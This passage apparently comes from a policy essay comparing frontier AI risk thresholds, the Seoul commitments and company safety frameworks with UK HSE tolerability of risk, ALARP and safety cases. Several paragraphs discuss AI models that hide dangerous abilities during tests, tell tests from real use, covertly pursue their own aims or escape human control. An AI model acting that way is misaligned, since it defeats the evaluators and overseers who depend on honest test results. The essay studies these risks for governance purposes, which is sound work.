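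Their principles resemble HSE's in one respect: no benefit can excuse a failure to make every reasonable effort to avoid an intolerable risk. They want developers to leave a margin of safety by drawing the line where a model adds "substantial" risk, before the risk becomes "severe". They also want developers to be able to report small increases in risk without penalty, since a company that had to stop after detecting any increase would have a reason not to look for one.

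HSE applies its limits to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The Berkeley researchers think some thresholds should instead ignore a model's guardrails, because users can often get round them or remove them by training the model further. This argument is strong for a model that anyone can download, since the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, but weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, where the company can restrict access and cut off a user. HSE assumes that unreliable safeguards reduce risk by less, which is more flexible but requires somebody to estimate how often they fail.

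The most specific figures are in the case study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They rely on "uplift" studies, in which one group of volunteers plans a fictitious attack using the internet, and another group uses the internet and the model. Experts then grade the plans. A model poses an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

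- It raises the attackers' probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another important quality of their plans by at least 25 percentage points.
- It takes them at least halfway from the level of a non-expert to that of an expert, provided that this is an improvement of at least 10 percentage points.

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose a study finds that a model raises success by 18 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 30. The estimate is below the threshold, but the true figure could be above it. In that case the researchers recommend a larger study.

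The 25-point figure matches an effect that Anthropic used as an early warning. It is large enough to measure, but nobody derived it from a tolerable number of attacks or deaths. A threshold like this can look cautious as a measure of ability and still permit a great deal of risk. In the invented example above, a model that added 24 points to the success rate of a complete attack would pass the first test, yet it would cause an extra attack about once every 83 years, which is 120 times the company's allowance. The effect on a complete attack could be smaller or larger, because the researchers apply the test to each stage.

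A second case study concerns models that deceive their evaluators, for instance by hiding a dangerous ability during tests. As a warning sign that is easier to measure, the researchers propose a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Without strong evidence that the model is safe, they would consider the risk intolerable if the model answered correctly at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

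The significance of this threshold depends heavily on the length of the test. A model that guessed would reach 60 per cent about a quarter of the time on a 20-question test, but only about 3 per cent of the time on a 100-question test. The researchers call the figure preliminary and point out the deeper problem that a model that recognised the test could answer at random and stay at 50 per cent.

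The third case study, on misinformation, has no general figure. Its threshold is false information that causes immediate severe harm, which could get worse if the information spreads rapidly. Bad advice about house plants matters less than bad advice about vaccines, so the researchers would set separate limits for each use. Elsewhere they give templates with the numbers missing, such as an "x%" increase in the reach of misinformation. They want governments and other groups to help set the numbers.

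### Added risk and its baseline

The Berkeley figures measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. This makes sense where the danger already exists. Criminals attacked computers before language models appeared, so it would be unreasonable to blame a new model for every attack. Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than the same percentage rise for shark attacks.

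Companies use different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used the information available on the web in about 2023 as its baseline, according to the Berkeley researchers. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers compared a model with human performance, with their own previous model or with competitors' models.

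The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a company allows a model to raise attackers' success rate by at most 5 percentage points, and each new model raises it by 4. If the company compares each model with a world without AI, the second release fails because the total increase has reached 8 points. If it compares each model with the previous one, every release passes, even though the fifth brings the total to 20 points. Ziosi and colleagues compare this second method to slowly boiling a frog, since the total danger can grow without any single company breaching its threshold.

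A fixed baseline also has a weakness, because a company that holds back its model may protect nobody if a comparable one is already free to download. But a model that its developer can still withdraw is different from one whose weights are public, and the Berkeley researchers warn that comparing each new downloadable model with the last one could let risk rise step by step. Koessler and colleagues add that if estimates took competitors' expected models into account, each company might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

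European transport regulators also compare new systems with old ones, but they do not allow a new system to be riskier than the existing state of the art. The AI thresholds permit an increase in risk over the baseline, so a company that updates its baseline with every model can add the full permitted increase each time. HSE's limits avoid this problem because they apply to the total risk from an activity, however dangerous its predecessor was.

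### Two decisions in 2026

In paragraph IV of the Seoul text, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below the threshold. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, had both. So by the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had written the whole promise into their policies.

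OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), it also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

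Critical is the top level in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for models that could create an unprecedented way to cause severe harm. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as after release, but does not ban these models. The August pause and the restricted release are consistent with that rule and suggest that a threshold without numbers can still change what a company does.

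OpenAI's release broke the Seoul promise if the threshold is a limit on ability, but not if it is a limit on residual risk and the restrictions reduced that risk enough. HSE would give a company credit for restrictions that work, but it would want to know how often they fail and how much risk is left. The word "sufficiently" gives an outsider no figure to check.

Anthropic dropped, rather than applied, its 2023 pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

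A serious argument for this change is that a pause by the more careful company may not make anyone safer if a rival is about to build an equally dangerous model, and may leave the less careful company in front. This is the marginal-risk argument again, with the rival's model as the baseline, and it has the same flaw. Every company can make the argument about every other, so all of them may continue at a level of risk that each would have refused alone.

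The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, but it lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so Anthropic could argue that it acted within the commitments. Still, a promise to stop gives little protection if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive. HSE does not accept cost as an excuse when a company's risks are above the upper limit. It can insist on this because the law also binds the company's British competitors, whereas Anthropic had no assurance that its rivals would also pause.

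A numerical threshold would have let outsiders ask how much risk remained after OpenAI's restrictions and how much more risk Anthropic would accept when a competitor was close behind, though it would not have prevented either decision.

### Would numbers make the thresholds better?

The main argument against numbers is that they would look more exact than they are. The Berkeley researchers cite an estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, that a laboratory accident could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Other experts heavily contested the estimate's assumptions. Even if the range is right, a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year falls inside it, so the estimate can't show whether the risk exceeds that limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide such uncertainty and mislead people who use it to compare different dangers.

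HSE's estimates are uncertain too, but its inspectors can use records of how often valves and pipes fail. An AI company has no comparable record of terrorists using its models, and the next model may behave differently from the last.

Companies can also manipulate numbers, but they can manipulate words too. In the biological attack example, a company could halve its estimated risk by assuming half as many attempts. With a threshold in words, a developer that gets an awkward test result can decide that the help its model gave was not "meaningful", and nobody can prove otherwise. If the company has published a calculation, a critic can at least find the assumption that changed.

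Supporters of numerical thresholds point to other industries, where the thresholds vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which Britain's Health and Safety Commission treats a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office sets the corresponding limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. An AI company could copy either figure and defend it as established practice while ignoring the other. Companies that set no figures may differ just as widely in the risk they accept, but nobody can see by how much.

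Figures also make it possible to add risks together. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. AI companies mostly judge each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they often leave out any rule for judging the total. A model just below every threshold could therefore be riskier than one that slightly exceeds a single threshold.

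HSE's old limits on chemicals in workplace air suggest a compromise, because regulators set them as concentrations instead of probabilities of death. A capability threshold is a similar substitute for risk, but evaluators may not agree on whether a model gives "meaningful" help as closely as inspectors with the same equipment would agree on a concentration.

Companies could remove much of that disagreement now by naming the test, the baseline and the result that counts as a breach. The Berkeley threshold of 25 points does this, although the figure is hard to justify. The European Code already requires measurable levels of risk and a safety margin to allow for testing errors and safeguard failures. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit the margin. Publishing a rough estimate of risk with each threshold, along with its assumptions, would also let outsiders judge whether the company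 had set the threshold sensibly.

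## The missing duty to keep reducing risk below the threshold

HSE's scale has two boundaries, and in the tolerable region between them a company may operate but must keep looking for ways to reduce the risk. The Seoul text has only one, a threshold above which severe risks are intolerable. It has no name for risks below the threshold and no general duty to reduce them further.

In AGORA's copy of the text, paragraph III calls for mitigations that keep risks "within defined thresholds". Paragraph V adds further mitigations "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". A company whose model is safely below the threshold therefore does not have to add more mitigations. It must monitor how close the model is to a breach, but it does not have to act as the model gets closer to one.

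Other approaches to risk also set a single threshold and don't require further reduction below it. Ziosi and colleagues summarise the usual risk management process as reducing a risk until it becomes acceptable. On this point the Seoul text resembles general risk management more than HSE's doctrine. This is more consistent with the drafters using a common vocabulary than with their borrowing from HSE.

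### What the companies promised below the threshold

The companies have some duties that apply at every level of risk. In the preamble they commit to "current best practices", which include attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting unreleased models against theft, and encouraging outsiders to report flaws. This resembles the British reliance on good practice. But British companies facing unusual or catastrophic hazards must also ask what else they could reasonably do, and the Seoul text doesn't require this.

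The closest the commitments come to a duty to keep reducing risk is paragraph V, where companies promise to "continually invest in advancing their ability" to carry out the first four paragraphs, including by making their mitigations more effective. This commits them to getting better at reducing risk, but not to reducing risk that is already below the threshold. A company could develop an effective filter for dangerous requests and still leave it off a model below the threshold because it annoyed customers.

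Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also requires anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work to carry out any research necessary to discover and, so far as is reasonably practicable, eliminate or minimise its risks. The same section requires the finished article to be safe so far as is reasonably practicable, so a designer who discovers a cheap and effective safeguard can't simply leave it out.

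Paragraph V is still useful, because research makes safeguards cheaper and companies may choose to use them. It would be much more useful alongside ALARP, because companies would find it harder to justify not using a safeguard as it became cheaper.

The Seoul text uses the word "disproportionate" once, in paragraph VII, on transparency. Companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The word therefore limits what companies must disclose and doesn't affect what they must spend on safety. The text also omits the "grossly" of the UK test, so a company needs a weaker reason to withhold information than a British employer needs to refuse a safety measure.

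### A hypothetical safeguard costing £3 million a year

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 10 in 100,000 annual chance that its model causes a disaster costing £20 billion, including the value of the lives lost. The company estimates the residual risk at 9 in 100,000. Its engineers propose a monitoring system that would cost £3 million a year and lower the risk to 6 in 100,000. These figures are invented.

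Under the Seoul text, the company can release the model without the monitoring system because the risk is already below the threshold. The same would be true if the system cost £3,000. But if the risk were 11 in 100,000, the company would have to install the system or get below the threshold some other way, whatever the price, or else not release the model. A small change in the estimate can therefore make an optional safeguard compulsory, even though its cost and benefit stay the same.

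ALARP starts from the safeguard instead. The monitoring system removes 3 in 100,000 of the yearly risk of a £20 billion disaster, so its expected benefit is £600,000 a year. The cost is five times the benefit. Whether that is grossly disproportionate depends on the disproportion factor:

| Disproportion factor | Where the factor comes from | Most the company must spend per year | Can it refuse the system? |
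|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary cost-benefit test | £0.6 million | Yes |
| 2 | HSE's proposal for low risks to the public | £1.2 million | Yes |
| 3 | HSE's highest proposed factor for workers | £1.8 million | Yes |
| 10 | HSE's proposal for high risks to the public | £6 million | No |
| 30 | Rarely exceeded, according to UKOPA | £18 million | No |

The last figure comes from slides for a meeting of pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2006), according to which the factor is rarely above about 30.

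The answer changes at a factor of 5. HSE expects a higher factor for greater risks, and has suggested at least 10 at the upper limit of what is tolerable. If the company's threshold marks that limit, a model at 9 in 100,000 is so close to it that the company should install the system. A company that set its threshold far below the limit could argue for a factor of 3 or 4 and refuse to install it. The two sides would then argue mainly about where the threshold lies on HSE's scale, which the Seoul text does not address.

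Once the system is running, the company has to consider the next option. Suppose a second safeguard would cost £8 million a year and lower the risk from 6 to 4 in 100,000. The cost is 20 times the £400,000 benefit, so at a factor of 10 the company may refuse. Under ALARP, this model's risk would stay at 6 in 100,000 until somebody found a cheaper safeguard, whereas under the Seoul text it would stay at 9 in 100,000.

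### The case for importing ALARP

A duty to keep reducing risk offers some protection against a badly chosen threshold. If the right limit in the example were 5 in 100,000, the company that stopped at the Seoul threshold would exceed it by 80 per cent, and the company that followed ALARP would exceed it by 20 per cent. This protection matters more for AI than for chemical plants because AI companies have much less evidence for choosing a threshold.

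The duty would also reduce the total risk from several models that are each below the threshold. If twenty companies each had a model at 9 in 100,000, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 556 a year. If each company installed the monitoring system, the chance would fall to about 1 in 834. No company has to install it under the Seoul text, because each model is below its own threshold.

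The other main advantage is that British law places the burden of proof on the employer. This suits AI because a developer knows what its safeguards cost and how well they work, while outsiders mostly do not. At present, if a critic points out that a company has left a cheap safeguard off a model below the threshold, nothing the company promised in Seoul obliges it to explain why.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three University of York researchers (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), cites work by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. They used a training method to cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The paper suggests that the developer might accept what is left as residual risk. Under ALARP, the developer could do so only after showing that the cost of the next reduction would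 be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If another cheap reduction were available, the developer would have to make it, even after a tenfold improvement.

ALARP already has some place in AI policy through the British government's October 2023 guide. OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from its most dangerous models sounds similar, but it has no test of cost and puts no burden of proof on the company.

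### Would it work without settled standards?

British inspectors usually check a company against recognised good practice, and frontier AI has little of it. Feakins and colleagues count this among the most significant challenges in setting safety requirements for advanced AI. In other industries, regulations and standards set out what a company must achieve. Ziosi and colleagues write that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models, and that some new practices at frontier companies may undermine established methods.

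HSE wrote its ALARP guidance partly for cases where good practice does not cover the risks, so the lack of standards does not rule the test out. But without standards, the test takes more work, because companies must argue from first principles, and the results are less consistent. Companies might also treat whatever they all do as good practice. HSE guards against this by assessing a practice before recognising it, but the Seoul text does not assign anyone to make that assessment.

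Another objection is that nobody can calculate a safeguard's benefit without knowing how likely a disaster is. If the monitoring system in the example removed only a tenth as much risk as the company thought, it would cost 50 times its benefit, and the company could refuse it even at a factor of 30. If it removed ten times as much, it would cost half its benefit, and even an ordinary cost-benefit test would require it. The system could remove that much risk only if the company had also badly underestimated the original risk.

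The company can work backwards, which is easier than estimating the exact risk. At a factor of 10, it must install a £3 million system if the system cuts the yearly risk by at least 1.5 in 100,000, so it only has to decide whether the reduction is that large. This does not help when the plausible range includes values above and below that figure. HSE generally advises taking the precaution in that case, and the burden of proof also favours doing so.

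Uncertainty about monetary values is a lesser problem that older industries share. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives figures for the cost to society of ordinary injuries and illnesses, and HSE warns of "considerable uncertainties" even in these.

### Competition and the cost of delay

The money an AI company spends on a safeguard may be a small part of the safeguard's total cost. Suppose the monitoring system delayed the model's release by a month, and the company expected to earn £100 million in that month. HSE lets a company count production lost as a direct result of a measure towards its cost. If the company counted all of this revenue, the first year's cost would be £103 million, about 172 times the benefit, and the company would not have to adopt the system under any factor in the table.

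Much of that sum is not a real loss. Some customers would buy a month later, and others would buy from a competitor, which hurts the company but costs society little. A regulator could exclude both kinds of sale from the calculation, since HSE already disregards a company's finances.

Ignoring these losses is fair only if competitors are under the same duty. A company that adopted ALARP alone would pay for safeguards that its rivals could omit, and Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause shows how hard it is to keep a costly promise when rivals are not bound by it. Companies in different countries would have to accept the duty together, or their governments would have to impose it. The objection is therefore strong against voluntary ALARP but weaker against a legal duty.

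HSE's scale already counts an activity's benefits once, so developers would be counting them twice if they argued against a safeguard on the grounds that AI will cure diseases and every month of delay will lead to more deaths. If a company could do this whenever somebody proposed a safeguard, a sufficiently useful product would never need any. It is reasonable to count deaths from delay in a particular case, for example when a hospital is waiting for the model, but the company should have to show that the safeguard causes the delay and that the hospital has no good alternative.

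Finally, ALARP can be slow. The UK Government acknowledges that uncertainty in the nuclear industry can increase the resources a project needs and may add cost and delay. It has agreed working principles with companies and regulators to deal with this. AI companies release models far more often than nuclear companies build reactors, so fully assessing every possible safeguard before each release would be impractical. They could reuse most of an assessment for the next model and spend their time on the safeguards whose cost or effect had changed.

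### Can ALARP deal with extinction?

Some researchers and company executives think that advanced AI could kill everyone. This possibility creates a problem for any method that multiplies probability by severity. If extinction is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is infinitely bad, and no company could justify releasing a model that carried such a chance.

Feakins and colleagues raise this problem and argue that ALARP "ameliorated" it. ALARP does not require a company to eliminate the risk, and appears to let it stop once further reductions would cost grossly more than the improvement they bring. The risk owner (Feakins and colleagues' term for the person or organisation responsible for the risk) might then decide to deploy the system despite the remaining risk.

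The argument fails if the company does the calculation literally. If the severity is infinite, any safeguard that lowers the probability at all has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The company would have to adopt every such safeguard, including not building the model, so ALARP would lead back to the ban it was meant to avoid.

Putting a finite value on extinction is of limited help in deciding how much a company must spend to prevent it. At HSE's 2003 figure of £1,336,800 for preventing a death, the deaths of eight billion people would come to about £10,700 trillion, without counting future generations. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company would have to spend up to about £107 million on a safeguard that removed a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but only £107,000 if it removed a one-in-a-trillion chance. Nobody can measure either probability,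 so the company could justify almost any spending limit by choosing its estimate.

On a more charitable reading, Feakins and colleagues have a qualitative judgement in mind. Managers could look at an expensive safeguard with a barely noticeable effect and conclude that it is not worth having. People do reason this way, and it does produce a stopping point. But the judgement still puts an implicit price on extinction, even if nobody calculates it. Suppose a company accepts a disproportion factor of 10 and refuses to spend £1 billion to remove a one in a million chance of extinction. The refusal makes sense only if the company values the loss of humanity at less than £100 trillion, or £12,500 for each person alive, which is less than a hundredth of HSE's figure.

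Feakins and colleagues also say that the risk owner may make the decision. Under British law the dutyholder decides first, but may later have to prove in court that the decision was right. A company would find it very difficult to prove that it had reasonably declined to reduce a risk to everybody on Earth.

The law excludes some remote dangers. Under section 6(10) of the 1974 Act, a supplier can disregard a risk if it shows that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances in which the risk would arise, and the courts do not apply the general duties to "trivial or fanciful" risks. A company that sells spreadsheet software would therefore not have to consider whether it might cause a global catastrophe. These exclusions would help a developer much less if its own safety framework discusses models that escape human control.

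ALARP can still help a company choose between safeguards against extinction. If two safeguards cost £5 million each, and one halves the chance of losing control of a model while the other reduces it by a tenth, the company should choose the first. It doesn't have to put a monetary value on extinction to make this choice, because the severity is the same in both cases, but it can't use this method to decide when to stop adding safeguards.

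HSE's upper limit is better suited to that task, because it restricts the probability of a disaster without weighing it against cost. Society would have to agree on a maximum chance of extinction, presumably far below the 1 in 5,000 a year that HSE uses for accidents killing 50 people, and a company whose risk exceeded it would have to stop. The Seoul threshold could serve as this limit if it had a number. British law doesn't rely on ALARP alone for ordinary industrial disasters either. According to HSE, companies need its consent before certain activities that could create a high risk to people.

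So ALARP at most eases the problem of extinction, which is all Feakins and colleagues claim for it. It is most useful for severe but limited harms below the threshold, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, where a company can put a rough value on the harm it would prevent.

### Does the 1974 Act already apply to AI developers?

British law already imposes part of the missing duty. HSE says in its statement on AI that the 1974 Act sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies whatever technology a workplace uses. Where AI affects health and safety at work, the law requires a risk assessment and controls that reduce the risk, including from cyberattacks, "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE hopes that AI will eventually stop being novel and that companies will manage its risks like any others.

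This duty falls most clearly on the organisation that uses the AI. A warehouse operator that lets a model direct its robots must protect the people who work beside them. A frontier developer has the same duty towards its own staff in Britain, but that duty has little to do with the dangers its models create elsewhere.

Section 6 comes closer to covering the developer, because it applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. In 2018 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it applied to AI that controls machinery, designs products or supports decisions affecting people's health and safety. The Department for Work and Pensions replied that the section "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". The department added that the law prescribes no particular tests, so the supplier must develop tests good enough to show that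 the product is safe.

On this view, a company that sells an AI system to British employers must already test it, tell customers how to use it safely, and update them if a serious risk becomes known. This goes further than the Seoul text in one respect, because the supplier must make the product as safe as is reasonably practicable even if the risk is far below any threshold.

The answer had little visible effect. Carnegie UK (2022), a foundation that had worked on the question with Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, complained to a parliamentary committee that the government's position had "languished in obscurity". It suggested asking companies such as Amazon whether their warehouse software had ever failed a safety test under section 6, and how they assessed the risks of rapid software updates. The Department for Work and Pensions was later asked what testing had been done on AI supplied to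 it, and described no tests in its reply.

Section 6 has limits that matter for frontier AI. Its main duty concerns safety while "a person at work" is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining the article. That could cover an engineer who damages a boiler by following a model's bad advice, but not a terrorist who uses the same model at home to design a weapon, because the terrorist is not at work. The section therefore does not fit the kind of misuse that most safety frameworks address. The duty also covers only matters within the supplier's control, and a customer's written promise to take specified safety measures can relieve the supplier of part of it.

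A ministerial answer does not bind the courts either. A judge might have to decide whether a model that customers use over the internet is an "article", and whether a company in California has supplied or imported it. The Act prevents someone who imports an article designed abroad from escaping responsibility by blaming the foreign designer. That works well for a machine that arrives at a port, but it is less clear who imports a model that stays on an American server.

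Section 3, the employer's duty to people outside its workforce, is broader. Read literally, it could cover a developer in London whose model helps somebody poison a city's water supply. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that the way the developer ran its business had exposed the public to the risk, even though a criminal chose to misuse the model.

HSE has not claimed such a wide role in its AI statement. The statement lists AI used in workplaces where HSE enforces the law, AI used in the design and supply of workplace machinery and products, and, more vaguely, cases where AI affects HSE's role "to protect people and places". HSE has also studied the use of AI at sites with major accident hazards, with support from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests and researches advanced AI. That work concerns AI as a component of dangerous plants and does not treat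 the model itself as the hazard.

The 1974 Act can therefore apply to a frontier developer as an employer and probably as a supplier of software for work. It might also cover the severe public risks in the Seoul text, though this use of the Act is untested, and there is little prospect of enforcing it against a company with no presence in Britain. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI, which could clarify what it expects of the companies that build the models as well as those that use them.

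## Safety cases: from British industry to the AI Security Institute

A company that claims to have reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable has to be able to prove it. Operators of the most hazardous British plants do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Since 2024 researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has made them a research programme. The AI researchers cite the industries they took the idea from, whereas readers can only guess at the origin of the word "intolerable" in the Seoul text.

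### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. This claim is usually too broad to test, so the author divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test result, a calculation or an expert's opinion to support it. The author also gives arguments for why the narrower claims together establish the broader one.

Suppose a company stores a toxic gas and claims that a person in the nearest house has a 1 in 80,000 chance of being killed by it each year. It supports this with three narrower claims (the figures are invented):

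- The tank leaks about once in 200 years, according to records from similar tanks.
- An emergency valve fails to stop 1 leak in 20, according to tests of the valve.
- A leak that the valve doesn't stop has a 1 in 20 chance of killing the person in the house, according to a model of how the gas spreads.

Multiplying the three figures gives 1 in 80,000. The company must also defend its assumptions, for instance that the valve works as well in a real leak as in the tests. If engineers tested it in a warm workshop, a reviewer could object that it might freeze in winter. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, and the company has to refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. To be 95 per cent confident that the valve fails no more than once in 20 times, the company would also need to see it work 59 times in a row in tests.

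A calculated risk of 1 in 80,000 is below HSE's upper limit for the public, but a company in a British high-hazard industry must also demonstrate that the risk is ALARP. It therefore lists the other measures it considered, such as a second valve, and shows that the cost of each one it rejected would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram. The two common notations are Claims Arguments Evidence, which uses only those three elements, and the more elaborate Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

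Unlike a checklist, a safety case has to be about outcomes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer must show why following a standard or running the best available tests made the system safe enough, not just record that it did so. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows this, which resembles the burden of proof under the 1974 Act.

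### Windscale, Piper Alpha and Grenfell

British industries have mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the first ones to the nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Until then, regulators had mainly checked whether companies followed detailed rules. Under the new approach, the regulator set a goal, and the operator, which knew the plant best, decided how to meet the goal and argued that it had done so. Safety cases are therefore older than the 1974 Act and more than twenty years older than HSE's three regions.

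In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that offshore operators produce safety cases, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this compulsory. An operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. Habli and colleagues, citing Cullen's report, say the most important benefit of a safety case is that it assures the operators themselves that they have understood their risks.

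The railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail accident of 1988. Construction is the latest industry to adopt them, for high-rise residential buildings, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

In several of these industries, including nuclear power and offshore oil, a regulator must approve a company's safety case before the company can build or operate a facility. A weak safety case can therefore stop a project, so the company has a strong reason to write a good one and the regulator has a reason to read it.

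There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues say that industries adopt them because they look sensible, and Buhl and colleagues note that most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners' opinion is weak evidence, since they have invested their careers in the method. Better evidence would be hard to get, because major accidents are rare and an industry usually changes much more after a disaster than its use of safety cases.

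### The Nimrod and the problem of paperwork

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had been largely a paperwork exercise. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they looked for confirmation and missed the danger.

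The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's 2025 review, which also proposed changing the gross disproportion test, made a similar criticism of nuclear safety cases in recommendation 5. The taskforce was concerned with cost and delay, whereas Haddon-Cave was investigating a fatal accident. Both criticisms can apply to the same safety case, because a document thousands of pages long is expensive to write and can make a critical weak step easy to miss.

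In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of this kind of work. They were among the first engineers to propose structured safety cases, and they now advocate a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. Whoever writes the case must record every serious doubt in it, and answer or accept each one before the case is complete. They must also judge evidence by how much it should change a reader's mind, so a test that a dangerous system would pass as easily as a safe one adds nothing.

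### How the method reached AI

AISI took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence. AISI's web page about its programme quotes Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The page does not mention HSE, ALARP or a tolerable level of risk. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* lists precedents in the car industry, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals, rail and healthcare. British nuclear and petrochemical companies have to show that their risks are ALARP, so AISI borrowed the form of argument from these industries without the test that British law attaches to it.

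AISI chose safety cases because companies protect their models in different ways and the technology changes quickly. A fixed list of required tests could soon be out of date, whereas a company can support a safety case with whatever methods suit its model. Buhl and colleagues add that developers know far more about their models than a regulator does, so it is efficient to make them explain why the models are safe. They acknowledge that outsiders may find a long technical argument harder to scrutinise than a clear rule, and that reviewers may sometimes accept a poor case because they have to rely on judgement.

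AISI also thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's, because it would depend on unsolved scientific problems. It therefore publishes "sketches", in which it guesses the missing details so that critics have something specific to criticise. When it described the programme, it had begun working with two frontier AI companies and with research groups including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

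Much of this work uses a classification of safety arguments from Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (March 2024). A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, or that it could cause one but can be trusted not to. For very advanced systems, the developer might instead defer to another AI system that it has good reason to trust as an adviser.

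Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published their paper seven months later. Three of them, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, had already discussed ALARP in their paper on risk thresholds, so they knew the British test when they helped write an example of an AI safety case. The objective in that example does not include the test.

The clearest reference to HSE comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who wrote their paper for a conference that AISI held in Berkeley, California, in November 2024. They describe the tolerability of risk as a social and political question about who bears a risk and who benefits from it. They cite the public inquiry into nuclear safety and HSE's 2001 document as the British answer. The conference took place six months after the Seoul summit, and Bloomfield and Rushby were outside engineers, so their citation is not evidence that the drafters in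 Seoul took "intolerable" from HSE.

In February 2025 AISI released two more papers, one on emerging practices in safety frameworks and the other on safety cases. The second, *Safety Cases* by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, suggests that safety cases could help companies fulfil the Seoul commitments. A safety case tests whether a particular system meets the company's own safety framework. The accompanying post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, gives an example. If a way around a model's safeguards appears on social media, the company's response team could consult the safety case to see whether the remaining safeguards are sufficient.

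### From top claim to test result: the cyber inability argument

AISI's most detailed early example is a template for arguing that a model can't seriously help anyone carry out cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument because it holds even if the model has no safeguards. Companies already relied on the same reasoning whenever they released a model because it had done badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The template makes each step explicit:

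1. The top claim is that the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk if the company deployed it. A full safety case would make the same claim about other dangers, such as biological weapons, and show that the combined risk is acceptable too.
2. The developer separates familiar kinds of attack from new kinds that AI might make possible. It can't test for attacks nobody has imagined, so it promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if a new danger appears, and take the model offline in an emergency.
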